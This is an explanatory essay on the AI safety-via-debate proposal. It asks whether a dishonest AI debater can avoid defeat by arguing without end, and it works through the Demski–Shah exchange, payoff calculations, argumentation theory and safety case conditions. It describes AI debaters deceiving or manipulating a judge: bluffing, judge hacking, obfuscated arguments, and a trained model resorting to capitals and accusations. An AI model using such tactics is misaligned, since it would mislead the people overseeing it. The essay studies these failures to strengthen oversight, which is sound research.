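# Can a dishonest debater avoid losing by arguing without end? The assumptions and scoring rules that would prevent it

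## The debate game and how a losing player can keep it going

AI safety via debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check unaided. Two AI systems, usually copies of one model, argue opposite sides of a question before a judge who knows less or reasons less well than they do. The judge, a person or a weaker AI model, picks the winner, and training makes the debaters more likely to argue in the ways that won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) introduced the method at the AI company OpenAI in *AI safety via debate*. Researchers have since trained language models with it, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes it as a promising training protocol that still lacks a reliable way to stop debaters from exploiting the judge. This exploitation is usually called judge hacking, which means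 winning through the judge's systematic errors instead of by being right.

"Debate" can also mean a technique in which several models discuss a question in turn and then vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses the term "judge-mediated debate" only for debate in which the outcome depends on what a judge finds convincing.

### The rules of 2018

The proposal starts from the limits of human feedback. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a picture, and can assess others they cannot perform, such as a simulated robot's backflip. But some answers have flaws too subtle for a person to notice, so Irving and colleagues have a second system point them out. That criticism may also be flawed, and someone must then criticise it in turn.

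In the debate game, two players see a question, and each chooses an answer. Both may choose the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A judge reads the exchange and decides which player gave the most true, useful information. The model learns by playing against itself (self-play), so its opponent gets stronger whenever it improves. After training, users need only the model's opening answer.

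The game is zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), the first player's payoff is the probability that the judge accepts its case, and the second player's is one minus that probability.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob then says Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans toward Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them sees no further way to change the judge's mind and resigns. The judge's certainty is not a reason to stop, since the judge might have felt certain about Bali before hearing about the passport.

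In a terminating argument, the chain of replies ends after finitely many steps in something the judge can check. Suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are below 2ⁿ, a range far too large for the judge to search. She must also state how many lie in the lower half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two half-counts is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, Bob picks again, and after about *n* rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had no winning reply. Arguments about vacations, or about whether a plan is safe, are not guaranteed to terminate.

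For these, the proposal relies on Irving and colleagues' central claim that in this game it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat whether this holds as an empirical question for each setting. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a paper from the same year (2018), restates the assumption as the claim that telling the truth is easier than lying. The two versions are not equivalent, because a lie can be easy to invent and still easy to expose.

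### What is optimal and what training finds

An equilibrium is a state in which neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. In an honest equilibrium, both players argue honestly and neither would do better by lying. Irving and colleagues hope that, if the central claim holds, both players try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every equilibrium.

Even if that is true of the game, training might still miss it. Irving and colleagues describe one way this could happen. Both players learn to be honest and, with no lies to rebut, forget how to expose them. One player then goes back to lying and wins for a while. OpenAI's plain-language introduction, *AI safety via debate* (2018), says that self-play has worked well for Go but has no theoretical guarantee. Training can't reward a good reply that the model never tries, so *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*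 (2025) still asks developers for "exploration guarantees", which are evidence that the model tried enough different strategies for its training to approach the equilibrium.

A claim about debate can be about perfect players, who find every convincing reply that exists, or about trained models, which find some of them. Much of the disagreement over endless argument arises because people have different players in mind.

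### Demski's game and the kitten

Abram Demski of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made a different case for debate in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. He wanted an argument that didn't depend on factored cognition, the hypothesis that hard questions break down into smaller ones that a person can check. He worried more about a judge who is easy to fool than about one who is slow. In his example, a person choosing a delivery route approves any route the AI describes as "democratic" or "peaceful", without checking the distances. The person can correct this mistake once someone explains it well enough, and the later turns of a debate in Demski's version are meant to provide such explanations.

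His main term is "defeater", a reply that convinces the judge that the previous statement fails. He assumes that every bad argument has one, because someone can explain why the argument is bad. He assumes the same of bad replies, and of bad replies to those. He asks what it would even mean for an argument to be indescribably bad. This assumption doesn't rule out dishonest defeaters, which are wrong or misleading replies that convince the judge that a sound statement fails.

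One player opens with a proposal, and the two then take turns. After each turn the debate ends with some probability, and it also ends when neither player has more to say. The judge assesses each statement as it is made, assuming that no later reply will defeat it.

In Demski's example, a person finds a $100 bill and asks what to do with it. The first AI says to buy a kitten. The second objects that the person may have to move soon, perhaps to a building that bans pets, and proposes a daily box of donuts for the office instead. The judge sides with the second AI. The first replies that a friend, Sally, would take the kitten in, and that the person's health-conscious colleagues would barely touch the donuts. The judge switches sides, and the second AI concedes.

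The losing player concedes because Demski's rules assign payoffs after each turn, and a player loses more from a defeated bluff than it gains from a successful one. Under the 2018 rules, only the final verdict counts, and conceding means losing.

### The last word

If the same exchange takes place under the 2018 rules and everything the first AI said about Sally and the donuts is true, the second AI has no honest reply left. In an extension of Demski's story, it could falsely claim that Sally is allergic to cats. The judge has no reason to doubt this and changes the verdict. The first AI truthfully answers that Sally looked after a neighbour's cat all last summer, and the judge changes the verdict back. The second AI then says that she took antihistamines that summer. If each side can always find another convincing reply, the winner is whoever speaks last.

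Demski puts the losing player's prospects at 50/50, against a sure loss if it had conceded. A short calculation shows where the figure comes from. Let *p* be the chance that the debate stops after any given turn. The player about to speak has the last word with probability

*p* + (1 − *p*)²*p* + (1 − *p*)⁴*p* + … = 1 / (2 − *p*).

When *p* is one in ten, this is about 53 percent, and it approaches 50 percent as *p* shrinks. The odds are near even because neither player knows when the debate will end. If the debate had a fixed number of turns, the player with the final turn would win.

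The 53 percent figure also assumes that both players always find the defeaters they need. Let *r* be the chance that a player finds a dishonest defeater to an honest statement, and *d* the chance that a player finds an honest defeater to a dishonest one. The figure assumes that both equal 1. If *d* stays at 1 and *r* falls to one half, the bluffer's chance of winning drops to about 8 percent, because the bluffer must find a new dishonest defeater on every turn while the opponent never fails. That is still better than the zero chance of winning without bluffing, so a player with nothing to lose should bluff whenever *r* is above zero. Making lies harder to find makes the bluff work less often but doesn't remove the reason to try it.

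Irving and colleagues anticipated parts of this. They compare a losing debater to a Go player who is behind and starts a large fight, which lowers the player's expected score but raises the chance of an upset. They also say that debate is not working if each new statement still swings the judge at the end, and they propose checking this by asking for the judge's opinion at several points to see whether it settles. Some of this behaviour has since appeared in trained models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Bob, who spoke second, easily swayed the judge. When the format gave Alice a third and final turn, she filled it with bold type, capital letters and accusations against Bob.

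In the comments under the post, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pressed Demski on whether bluffing spoils the equilibrium. Shah argued that a dishonest debater may well keep the game going without winning, and that the equilibrium depends on what wins. If the first player answers honestly and the second then tries every trick, the first player's answer is still usable. Demski replied that a player who would otherwise lose for certain has a rational reason to abandon honesty for a near-even chance. Both are right given their assumptions, since Shah assumes that the honest player eventually makes a statement nobody can convincingly attack, while Demski assumes that this never happens.

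Demski later added a note to his post withdrawing part of the analysis. He had argued that his payoffs were needed to stop a dishonest player from arguing forever. He wrote in the note that if a dishonest player can argue forever, the bigger problem is that a human judge cannot tell an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one. He conceded that he had not given much of an argument for his payoffs.

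### Three kinds of endless argument

"Arguing forever" covers three different situations, and the remedy for one may do nothing for another.

The chain of replies may never end. In Demski's example, a player claims that 2 + 2 = 5 because 2 + 3 = 6 and 2 + 2 must be one less. Asked to defend 2 + 3 = 6, the player can appeal to 2 + 4 = 7, and so on. Each claim is consistent with the one that supports it, so the error is never exposed, and extra time doesn't help the honest player.

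The chain may also end, but only after the debate's limit. Irving and colleagues consider a 100-step debate about who wins a board game, where the losing side can put off defeat for more than 100 moves. Professional Go games rarely pass 400 moves, but mathematicians have constructed games that last more than 10⁴⁷. Ordinary arguments can also outlast a debate. A commenter under Demski's post imagines a ten-minute case that takes twenty minutes to rebut, with the rebuttal taking forty minutes to answer and the next reply eighty, and every speech convincing while it lasts. A longer debate would in principle settle such disputes. When the debate can't be extended, Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a player who says that the question cannot be resolved in the time available and then shows this by avoiding defeat until the debate ends.

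In the remaining case, the debate finishes on time but the flaw stays hidden. An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false conclusion, with a flaw that neither debater can locate, though both may know it exists. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that dishonest debaters could often construct such arguments. The dishonest player then wins without having to prolong the debate.

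Researchers differ on what would make a player with a false case run out of convincing things to say. Shah's answer is the existence assumption, that at least some honest statements have no dishonest defeater. Demski prefers the weaker difficulty assumption, under which dishonest defeaters may always exist but are harder to find during training than honest ones. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues instead looked for rules that drive a dispute down to a claim the judge can check. Theorists who prove theorems about debate promise an honest win only for robust arguments, those whose conclusions still hold when individual steps contain small errors.

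## The view that some true claims must have no convincing reply

In the comments under *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Shah defends zero-sum debate on the assumption that some honest statements have no convincing reply. If that is true and the debate is long enough to reach one of them, the honest player gets the last word whatever the opponent does. If it is false, he thinks no scoring rule will help.

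### A proof for debates of unlimited length

Shah starts from a weak form of factored cognition, which assumes that for any question with a correct answer, there is a tree of claims supporting that answer. The answer is at the top, the claims it rests on are just below, and so on down to the ends of the branches, where the judge can check every claim directly. Higher up, the judge can confirm that a claim is right if the claims just beneath it are right, and never approves a wrong claim on the strength of right ones. Shah needs only that the tree exists, because the debaters have to find it, whereas the strong form of the hypothesis requires a person to work it out unaided.

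Demski gives a toy example in which the answer, 2 + 2 = 4, is supported by the claims 2 − 1 = 1, 2 + 1 = 3 and 1 + 3 = 4. Anyone who accepts all three must accept the answer, since the argument only moves 1 from one number to the other.

Suppose an honest player goes first. It states the true answer together with the claims directly beneath it. The judge can see that the answer follows from those claims, so the second player must either concede or dispute one of them. If it disputes one, the first player defends that claim in the same way, with the claims beneath it. Each dispute takes the debate down one level. Because the tree is finite, the players eventually reach a claim at the bottom, and the first player wins when the judge checks that claim and finds it true.

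No strategy does better than winning every time, so honesty is an equilibrium policy for the first player. Shah adds that when both players choose their answers at the same time, by a similar argument, an honest player has at least an even chance of winning. Neither player can guarantee itself more than that in a symmetric zero-sum game, so honesty is an equilibrium there too.

The tree can be enormous because the debate follows only one path through it. If every claim rests on two others and there are 30 levels below the answer, the bottom level has about a billion claims, and the players reach one of them after 30 disputes. The prime-counting game of 2018 works this way.

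The proof is valid, but it assumes that no clever reply will change the judge's mind about a claim the judge "can check", or about any step from lower claims to higher ones. It therefore already makes the existence assumption for the claims at the ends of the tree. Demski's judge, who approves any delivery route described as "peaceful", doesn't meet this standard.

Shah at first believed he could derive the tree from Demski's assumption that every bad argument has a defeater. He would pair an answer with its best defeater, pair that defeater with its own best defeater, and so on, trusting perfect players to find the best reply each time. Demski objected that this covers only the questions his version of debate can answer. If Plato ate fish two days before he met Socrates and no trace of the meal survives, then "fish" is the true answer to what he ate that day, but no argument of any size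 supports it.

Shah replied that an AI system in this position should say that nobody can answer the question with the information available, and that an opponent who disputes this will fail if challenged to do better. He later recognised that he had been defining an honest answer as one supported by arguments that eventually have no defeaters. He still found this definition useful for theory but agreed that it doesn't correspond to reality, and he conceded that Demski's assumptions don't seem to yield the tree. On that definition, every honest answer automatically has a terminating argument, so the open question is how many of the answers people want from AI systems are honest in this sense.

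### When all arguments end, when some do, and when none does

Shah's conclusions depend on how many arguments terminate.

If every line of argument ends within the length of the debate, the honest player always gets the last word and wins, so honesty is the only equilibrium.

If most lines of argument end quickly but some go on forever, an honest strategy usually does well, but in some places a player can replace it with a dishonest one that does equally well.

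If every statement has a defeater, no line of argument ends, and honesty and dishonesty are both equilibria. Demski accepted this for players who choose their answers at the same time, and called the result a very weak equilibrium. Two honest players who give the same answer tie. A player who gives a worse answer and then argues endlessly also ties on average, so it loses nothing by lying. Shah agreed, and said the equilibrium weakens as more honest claims have dishonest defeaters.

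A calculation shows how much a few unanswerable statements could be worth. For a perfect player, *r* is simply the share of honest statements that have a dishonest defeater. Keep *d* at 1, and let *p* again be the chance that the debate stops after any given turn. A bluffer about to speak then wins with probability

*rp* / (1 − *r*(1 − *p*)²).

If nine in ten honest statements have a dishonest defeater, the bluffer wins 33 percent of the time when *p* is one in ten, 8 percent when it is one in a hundred, and less than 1 percent when it is one in a thousand. If every honest statement has one, the bluffer wins 50 percent of the time or slightly more, however long the debates become. In long debates, then, the honest player needs only an occasional statement with no defeater to win most of the time.

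This is about the best case for Shah's position, and it assumes the safe statements are scattered at random. A capable liar would look for places without any. Demski made this point in passing when he said the dishonest player needs only enough convincing replies to steer the conversation to where they never run out. Suppose a true opening statement has two dishonest defeaters. If the honest player has an unanswerable reply to the first, but the second leads to an endless exchange, a liar who knows this will choose the second.

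So the existence assumption is necessary for a guaranteed honest win but not sufficient. Shah offers it only as something Demski "also" needs. A guarantee requires that the honest player always has a reply from which it can still force an end, whichever dishonest defeater the liar picks at each turn.

### The symmetry argument

Shah also argued that Demski could not escape the problem by changing the payoffs. In the worst case, every statement, honest or not, has a defeater, meaning a convincing reply, and the players cannot tell from the structure of the game which statements are honest. For any honest policy, there should then be an equivalent policy that is dishonest at least some of the time. No scoring rule based on the judge's opinion can therefore make honesty the unique equilibrium.

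He expected that in such a game, either the first player would say something and the second would concede, or the players would exchange arbitrary defeaters until the debate stopped and whoever spoke last won.

The argument is informal, and it isn't obvious that it works. Even if every statement has a defeater, honest and dishonest statements could differ in other ways. For example, a lie might have a hundred defeaters and a truth only one. But this difference doesn't matter if the judge finds each statement either convincing or unconvincing and the score depends only on the sequence of those verdicts. A player needs only one defeater to convince the judge, so the player whose turn it is can always do so, whatever anyone said before. Every position therefore offers the same choice between convincing the judge and failing to, and either choice leads to a position that offers it again.

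In any equilibrium where the first player opens honestly, we can replace the opening with a lie that the judge finds equally convincing and have the players continue in a way that produces the same verdicts. The payoffs stay the same and neither player gains a new option, so this is an equilibrium too. Shah's conclusion therefore holds however many points the rule assigns to each verdict.

It depends on several conditions, and each leaves a way out:

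- The verdicts must be all-or-nothing. If judges were reliably more confident in true statements than in false ones, a rule that paid by confidence could favour honesty.
- The score must use nothing except the judge's verdicts. Shah allows that some method outside the debate might tell the AI which arguments are good. Demski imagines a tool that looks inside a neural network for reasoning about how to deceive people and penalises it.
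- The players must find every defeater that exists. Without this condition the difficulty assumption becomes relevant.

The conclusion also concerns only whether an honest equilibrium is unique. An honest equilibrium can exist alongside dishonest ones, and training might happen to reach it. Demski accepted the argument with this limitation and agreed that, for sufficiently smart players, nothing distinguishes an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one.

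### The same division in argumentation theory

Argumentation theory studies which arguments a reasonable person can accept when some of them attack others. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, aimed to formalise the old saying that whoever has the last word laughs best. In his opening example, two people whose countries are at war argue over who is blocking negotiations. The first complains that the second's government doesn't recognise his. The second replies that the first's government doesn't recognise hers either. The first then says that her government is a terrorist government, which would justify not recognising it. If the argument ends there, the first person wins because he had the last word.

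Dung ignores the content of arguments and considers only which arguments attack which. He calls a set of arguments stable if no member attacks another and every argument outside the set is attacked by some member. He also defines more cautious and more permissive kinds of acceptable set. He proves that all these definitions give the same single set whenever there is no infinite sequence in which each argument is attacked by the next.

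Whether an opening statement stands can depend on where the chain of attacks ends. Suppose A₁ attacks the opening statement A₀, A₂ attacks A₁, and so on up to A₄, which nothing attacks. A stable set attacks every argument outside it, so A₄ must be inside. That puts A₃ out, A₂ in, A₁ out and A₀ in, so the opening statement stands. Adding an A₅ that attacks A₄ reverses the status of every earlier argument. Bench-Capon, in *Dilemmas and Paradoxes*, compares this to a lover pulling petals from a daisy, where the answer depends on whether the number of petals is odd or even.

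If the chain never ends, it has two stable sets. Dung shows that a set is stable exactly when it consists of all the arguments it doesn't attack. Only A₁ attacks A₀, only A₂ attacks A₁, and so on, so an argument belongs to a stable set exactly when the next one doesn't. One stable set therefore contains all the opening player's statements (A₀, A₂, A₄ and so on), and the other contains all the opponent's (A₁, A₃, A₅ and so on). The pattern of attacks gives no reason to prefer either set.

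Dung's most cautious definition starts with the arguments that nothing attacks and adds those they defend. In the endless chain, every argument has an attacker, so the resulting set is empty.

Bench-Capon describes the same deadlock, which he calls a dilemma, in loops with an even number of arguments. If John says that Mary's statement is false and Mary says that John's is false, a listener can believe either one but not both. Bench-Capon observes that legal systems resolve such deadlocks by giving someone the power to choose. A debate judge already has that power, but the debate was supposed to give the judge grounds for using it well.

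Dung's theorem concerns sets of arguments, with no players, payoffs or time limits, so applying it to Shah's cases is an extrapolation, but the match is close. Demski assumes that every dishonest statement has an honest defeater and that no honest statement has one. The honest statements then always form a stable set, because none of them attacks another and together they attack every dishonest statement. This holds whether or not arguments terminate, just as honesty is an equilibrium in all of Shah's cases. The honest set is the only stable one, by Dung's theorem, if no chain of attacks is endless. If endless chains are possible, there may be a second stable set in which dishonest statements defend one another.

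If every line of argument terminates, Dung's theorem guarantees a single acceptable set of arguments, but not that its members are true. A lie that no argument attacks would belong to the set. Demski's assumption that bad arguments always have defeaters rules this out, so the honest player needs his assumption as well as Shah's.

The honest player also doesn't need every line of argument to end, only a way to cut off those that don't. If we add to the endless chain an argument that attacks A₁ and that nothing attacks, A₀ is secure however long the rest of the chain continues.

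### The liar who builds a tree of its own

In Shah's proof, the second player has to dispute one of the first player's claims. Demski replied by imagining a second player that refuses to.

The first player says that 2 + 2 = 4 and gives the three supporting claims. The second player answers with the endless case for 2 + 2 = 5, which rests on 2 + 3 = 6, then on 2 + 4 = 7, and so on. When asked which of the three claims is wrong, the second player says that it doesn't know. It says that the first player may have a huge argument tree that would take a long time to examine, but that its own argument shows there must be a mistake somewhere in that tree. It then asks the first player to find the wrong assumption in the case for 2 + 2 = 5. If the debate turns to that case, it moves away from the honest player's tree, which is short.

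Every claim in this series has the form 2 + *n* = *n* + 3, and each follows from the next by subtracting 1 from both sides. The claims are therefore all true or all false together, and checking the steps between them will never show which. Working in the other direction quickly exposes the error. If 2 + 2 were 5, then 2 + 1 would be 4 and 2 + 0 would be 3, which any judge can reject. The liar can argue without end only because the liar chooses the direction. An honest player who could draw consequences from the liar's claims, as well as ask for support for them, would finish this debate in two steps. A less tidy question may not have such a short refutation.

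The honest player can also ask how long the liar's argument will be. If the debate has no limit, a liar who names a length will eventually reach it without having completed the argument. If the debate has a finite but unknown length, the liar can name one too long to reach, or avoid answering. Demski was willing to accept Shah's proof if disputes had to go into the first player's claims. He would also accept it for an endless debate in which players had to answer questions, for instance because the judge treated repeated evasion as lying.

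Shah said that this was why he preferred versions of debate in which each side must rebut the other's argument. He added that a player who raises no objection to the opponent's tree in effect admits that the tree would probably hold up. Demski answered that the player could tell the judge that the error lies too deep to find. That excuse is somewhat plausible, given the obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano reported.

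Demski also pointed out that the rules Shah had cited let a dishonest player choose which objection the debate pursued, so that player could still lead the judge into their own tree. Shah proposed exploring both players' arguments in parallel, which would only double the work. Demski agreed that this would be easy to add.

With that change, the proof mostly works again. The honest player finishes their case and the judge checks it, while the liar's case is still unfinished. The judge then needs a rule that a finished case beats an unfinished one, which is fair only if honest cases are short enough to finish.

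### Debates of fixed length

Shah acknowledged that his argument becomes "murkier" here. A debate limited to *N* rounds requires every question to have a tree at most *N* levels deep, not just a finite tree, and he said that this version of the hypothesis is presumably not true.

The liar also controls which path the debate takes, by choosing which claims to dispute. If thousands of branches in the tree end after three steps and one ends after three hundred, the liar will steer the debate down the long one. The depth that matters is therefore that of the longest branch.

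Guaranteeing that a debate will eventually end is easy but, by itself, of little use. If the rules cap each statement at 1,000 characters and forbid repetition, the players must eventually run out of things to say. But 26 letters and a space are enough to make more than 10¹⁴⁰⁰ strings of that length. Any real debate would stop long before the players had used them all, and whoever happened to be speaking at that point would have the last word.

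A practical debate needs a considerably stronger assumption than the one Shah stated. However the opponent attacks, the honest player must be able to reach a statement with no convincing reply before the debate ends. Shah's proof gives good reason to think that honesty wins where this assumption holds, as it does in the prime-counting game, but no reason to think that it holds in a dispute about whether a plan is safe.

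### Whether such statements exist

By the end of the exchange, Shah and Demski agreed about most of the logic but still differed over what to assume about people. Shah expects that debaters will sometimes make honest arguments that no dishonest argument can defeat, so he doesn't expect dishonesty to be a good strategy. Demski finds it natural to suppose that a convincing reply to anything exists somewhere among all possible strings of text. He isn't sure of this, but he calls it the conservative assumption because he has no strong reason to think human judges are so hard to manipulate that it would be false.

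Shah's assumption is more plausible for claims that the judge can check directly. A judge who can divide a number by 7 and look at the remainder has little need to listen to arguments about the result, but one who has to weigh testimony or predict how a plan will turn out has no comparable check. Even for a single statement, the assumption is hard to confirm by experiment, because a search that finds no convincing reply may just have been too weak to find one. That possibility is difficult to dismiss for an AI system much better at persuasion than anything people have tested. Demski preferred to rely on the difficulty assumption.

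## The view that lies need only be harder to find during training

Demski came to the difficulty assumption late in his exchange with Shah. In the comments under *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, he admitted that he had been talking about an honest equilibrium without noticing that he was assuming misleading replies don't exist. He wanted a weaker assumption. Even if some sentence would persuade the judge that Sally can't take the kitten, a debater tries only a tiny fraction of possible sentences during training. It may find honest replies to lies far more often than convincing lies about true statements.

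This is a claim about training because perfect players would know every convincing lie and so have no difficulty finding one. Demski conceded that his earlier remarks about a 50 percent chance of finding a plausible lie made no sense as a description of equilibrium, but he thought they still made sense for "any realistic level of training".

Shah's symmetry argument doesn't apply here because it depends on players finding every defeater. Shah agreed that a difference in difficulty could support the claim that debate will lead to honest policies in practice.

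### Who runs out of replies first

Demski gave no formula, but a simple model shows how much a difference in difficulty could achieve. Suppose an honest statement stands and the liar must answer it. The players then alternate with no time limit, and whoever first fails to find a convincing reply loses. The liar fails immediately with probability 1 − *r*. To face the same test again, the liar must find a reply and the honest player must answer it, which happens with probability *rd*. The liar's total chance of losing is therefore

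(1 − *r*) + *rd*(1 − *r*) + (*rd*)²(1 − *r*) + … = (1 − *r*) / (1 − *rd*).

The last column of the table shows the share of debates still undecided after 20 exchanges, which is (*rd*)²⁰. An exchange is one reply from each player.

| *r* | *d* | Liar eventually loses | Undecided after 20 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 96% | almost none |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 91% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 53% | 1.5% |

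In the middle row, the liar fails ten times as often as the honest player, though their success rates of 99 and 99.9 percent look nearly the same. The difference matters because a debate without a limit ends only when someone fails. "Harder to find" should therefore be read as a comparison of failure rates. In the bottom row, the players are equally skilled, and the liar does slightly worse than even only because it has to answer first.

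The last column matters because any real debate has a limit, and in the middle row most debates reach it before they end by themselves. If the debate stops after 20 exchanges, the honest player has spoken last and the liar wins about 2 percent of the time. If the liar gets one more reply, it wins about 81 percent of the time. The designers can't arrange for the honest player to speak last, because they don't know which player is honest. It would take about 210 exchanges, or 420 statements, for nine in ten of these debates to end by themselves.

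The formula also assumes that *r* and *d* stay the same and that success on one turn is independent of success on the next, which is unlikely in real arguments. Suppose that convincing lies are plentiful on 30 percent of topics and nonexistent on the rest. A researcher who tested single replies across all topics would measure *r* as 0.3, as in the top row. But on the topics with plentiful lies, the liar never runs out, so the honest player, with *d* at 0.9, eventually fails. The liar then wins 30 percent of unlimited debates instead of 4 percent. If it can also choose the topic, it wins nearly all of them.

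### Learning to lie in small steps

Demski's best argument for the difficulty assumption is based on how models learn. Gradient descent, the usual training method, makes small changes to a model's parameters in whatever direction would have improved its recent results. An honest model that drifts slightly toward lying will lie badly at first, and a competent opponent will expose it, so training will push it back toward honesty. To profit from lying, the model "would have to invent the whole art of lying in one gradient descent step". Demski pictured honesty as a basin that the model can't escape in one step, even if good dishonest strategies exist outside it. He offered this as the strongest version of a view he had previously held implicitly.

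The argument works best for a player that can make an honest case. Suppose an honest opening wins nine debates in ten, a crude lie wins one in twenty, and a polished lie would win every time. Each small shift toward crude lying lowers the model's score, so ordinary training may never reach the polished lie.

A player with nothing honest left to say, however, loses nothing by bluffing badly under the 2018 rules. Demski himself pointed out that a strategy of being honest except when honesty would mean conceding can invade a population of honest players. If *d* is 0.9, the formula gives a liar that finds a convincing reply one time in a hundred (*r* = 0.01) a win in about 0.1 percent of unlimited debates. That share rises to 1 percent when *r* is 0.1, 4 percent at 0.3, 13 percent at 0.6 and 47 percent at 0.9. Every improvement in lying raises the score, so in this part of the game training can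 move toward better lying without first lowering it.

If *d* were exactly 1, the bluffer would never win an unlimited debate, and training would neither encourage nor discourage bluffing. Demski reached the same result in evolutionary terms. He wrote that nothing selects against the bluffing strategy, and that selection could favour it once players sometimes miss the honest refutation of a lie.

The model may not bluff only in lost positions. In self-play one model takes both roles, so it can use what it learns about deceiving the judge when losing to choose an opening statement. By then its lies may no longer be crude, and the first step away from honesty may no longer lower its score.

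The incentive to stall to avoid losing a debate doesn't depend on the details of Demski's game. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) models debate mathematically and argues that even a very simple version, called feature debate, captures this incentive. In the experiments in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the critic often conceded early in training but rarely did later, although some of its later criticisms were sound.

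In the small-steps argument, the player also starts with no skill at lying. But developers usually start with a language model already trained on enormous amounts of human writing, including advertising, propaganda and courtroom rhetoric. Such a model can already lie, so it only has to learn that the judge rewards lying.

Irving and colleagues raised a related worry when they discussed attempts to manipulate a judge outright. A debate system could be safe because the players stay honest throughout training, or because an honest player can correct a sudden large defection. They warned that a system with only the first kind of safety is probably not stable under large disturbances. Demski's basin offers only the first kind. If a change of judge, a new batch of questions or an unlucky update pushes the model out of the basin, the argument gives no reason to expect it to return.

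### Surviving one reply or surviving the whole debate

Honesty might also arise in stages, starting with the opening statement. Demski described this possibility when a commenter objected that a judge who doesn't trust claims made deep in a debate will rarely get a good answer from it. A few bad claims can make a large argument tree fail, so the commenter thought people might have to run an exponential number of debates before one produced a correct answer.

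Demski replied by distinguishing two kinds of honesty:

- A statement has what he called a-honesty if no a-honest reply would make the judge stop believing it. It only has to survive the next turn.
- A statement has b-honesty if the judge would still believe it after a debate of many turns in which the other statements are also b-honest.

Suppose someone claims that a route visits every city on a list and is less than 1,000 kilometres long. If this is false, a single reply can name the missing city or the wrong distance. A judge can therefore accept an unchallenged route by assuming only that debaters avoid lies that one reply would expose. A claim about the number of primes below 2ⁿ is harder to settle, because the judge can't check a reply such as "your count for the lower half is wrong". That reply persuades only a judge who trusts that the rest of the debate would support it.

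Demski thought that training could establish one-reply honesty step by step. If honest refutations are slightly easier to find than dishonest ones, lies in opening statements lose more often than true openings, so openings become more honest. Lying in the first replies then becomes a losing strategy, and later replies become more honest in the same way. At each stage, an honest player has to find only one good refutation.

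Demski saw no similar starting point for whole-debate honesty. The judge can trust a claim about a huge calculation only if the rest of the debate is already honest. Early in training it isn't, and debaters can learn to push their contradictions deeper into the debate, out of reach. The designers could tell the judge to assume that one debater is honest, but Demski wanted judges to give sincere opinions throughout training, and early on that assumption would usually be false.

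Demski proposed training with an ordinary judge until there was good reason to trust the debaters' one-reply honesty, then freezing that version of the model. The judge could consult the frozen model during the next round of training to recognise more sophisticated refutations. The debaters might become less honest for a while as they adapted to the stronger judge. Once they had adapted, the designers would freeze them too and repeat the process. Over many rounds, this might extend to the large calculations that whole-debate honesty was supposed to cover. Demski didn't claim to have a training procedure that achieves even the first round.

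However, the definition of one-reply honesty gives no starting point. It counts a statement as honest exactly when no honest statement defeats it, the condition that Dung's stable sets satisfy. Both stable sets in an endless chain meet this condition, and similarly, a population of liars who defend one another's lies could satisfy the definition just as a population of honest players could. Only the initial difference in difficulty favours the honest population, so everything that happens later in training depends on that difference.

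### What the assumption has to say

The claim that lies are harder to find omits most of what a designer would need to know, including who the judge is. The judge matters because *r* and *d* measure success in convincing a particular judge. Demski's judge approves any route described as "peaceful", so a model needs to learn only one word to get *r* close to 1, while telling that judge the truth may take several sentences about distances. The same pair of debaters could have a low *r* with a careful specialist as judge and a high *r* with a tired volunteer.

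The assumption must also hold at every depth the liar can reach. It isn't enough for it to hold on average, because the liar will choose the statements where lying is easiest. Demski faced this problem when he estimated how much harder lying would have to be under his payoffs, which let a player lose twice as much as it could gain. Roughly, lying had to be more than twice as hard as telling the truth, but he noted that a general argument would need this ratio to hold between the easiest lie and the hardest true refutation.

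The condition must also hold throughout training, and success can undermine it. Irving and colleagues give the example of honest players who forget how to expose lies, which lowers *d*. In the middle row of the table, the liar loses 91 percent of unlimited debates. If *d* falls from 0.999 to 0.9 while *r* stays at 0.99, the liar loses only 9 percent.

One remedy is to have the current model debate older versions of itself, so that it keeps encountering lies. Irving and colleagues note that the first version of AlphaGo, the Go program, trained against a pool of its older versions, while later versions did not. They don't regard the method as guaranteed to work. They also suggest giving each debater access to the other's internal activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it works, which would make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". A debater could then know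 that its opponent was lying and still fail to persuade the judge, so access to activations raises *d* only if detection leads to an explanation that the judge accepts.

A usable version of the assumption would therefore say that, for a particular judge, the liar fails to find a convincing reply several times as often as the honest player does, at every point the liar can steer the debate to and at every stage of training. It would also say that the liar's failures come before the debate ends. When Shah asked why anyone could assume that training had already reached a sufficiently honest state, Demski answered that he had no reason to think so, and that this was what people usually try to argue about debate.

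### The conditions in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* sets one out for a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The case is meant to show that debate training would keep the agent's answers correct in all but a small fraction of cases. To use it, a developer would have to establish several things about training, and according to the paper, nobody can yet establish many of them.

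Training must first reach an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither debater could gain much by switching to another policy, even a very different one. A developer can see when further training no longer helps much, but this shows only that small changes to the policy have stopped helping. The evidence that large changes would not help either is weak. Fast algorithms for finding equilibria exist for certain games small enough to write out in a table, but debate is not one of them. The paper also warns that justifying knowledge a model has learned as a rule of thumb might require a very large argument tree.

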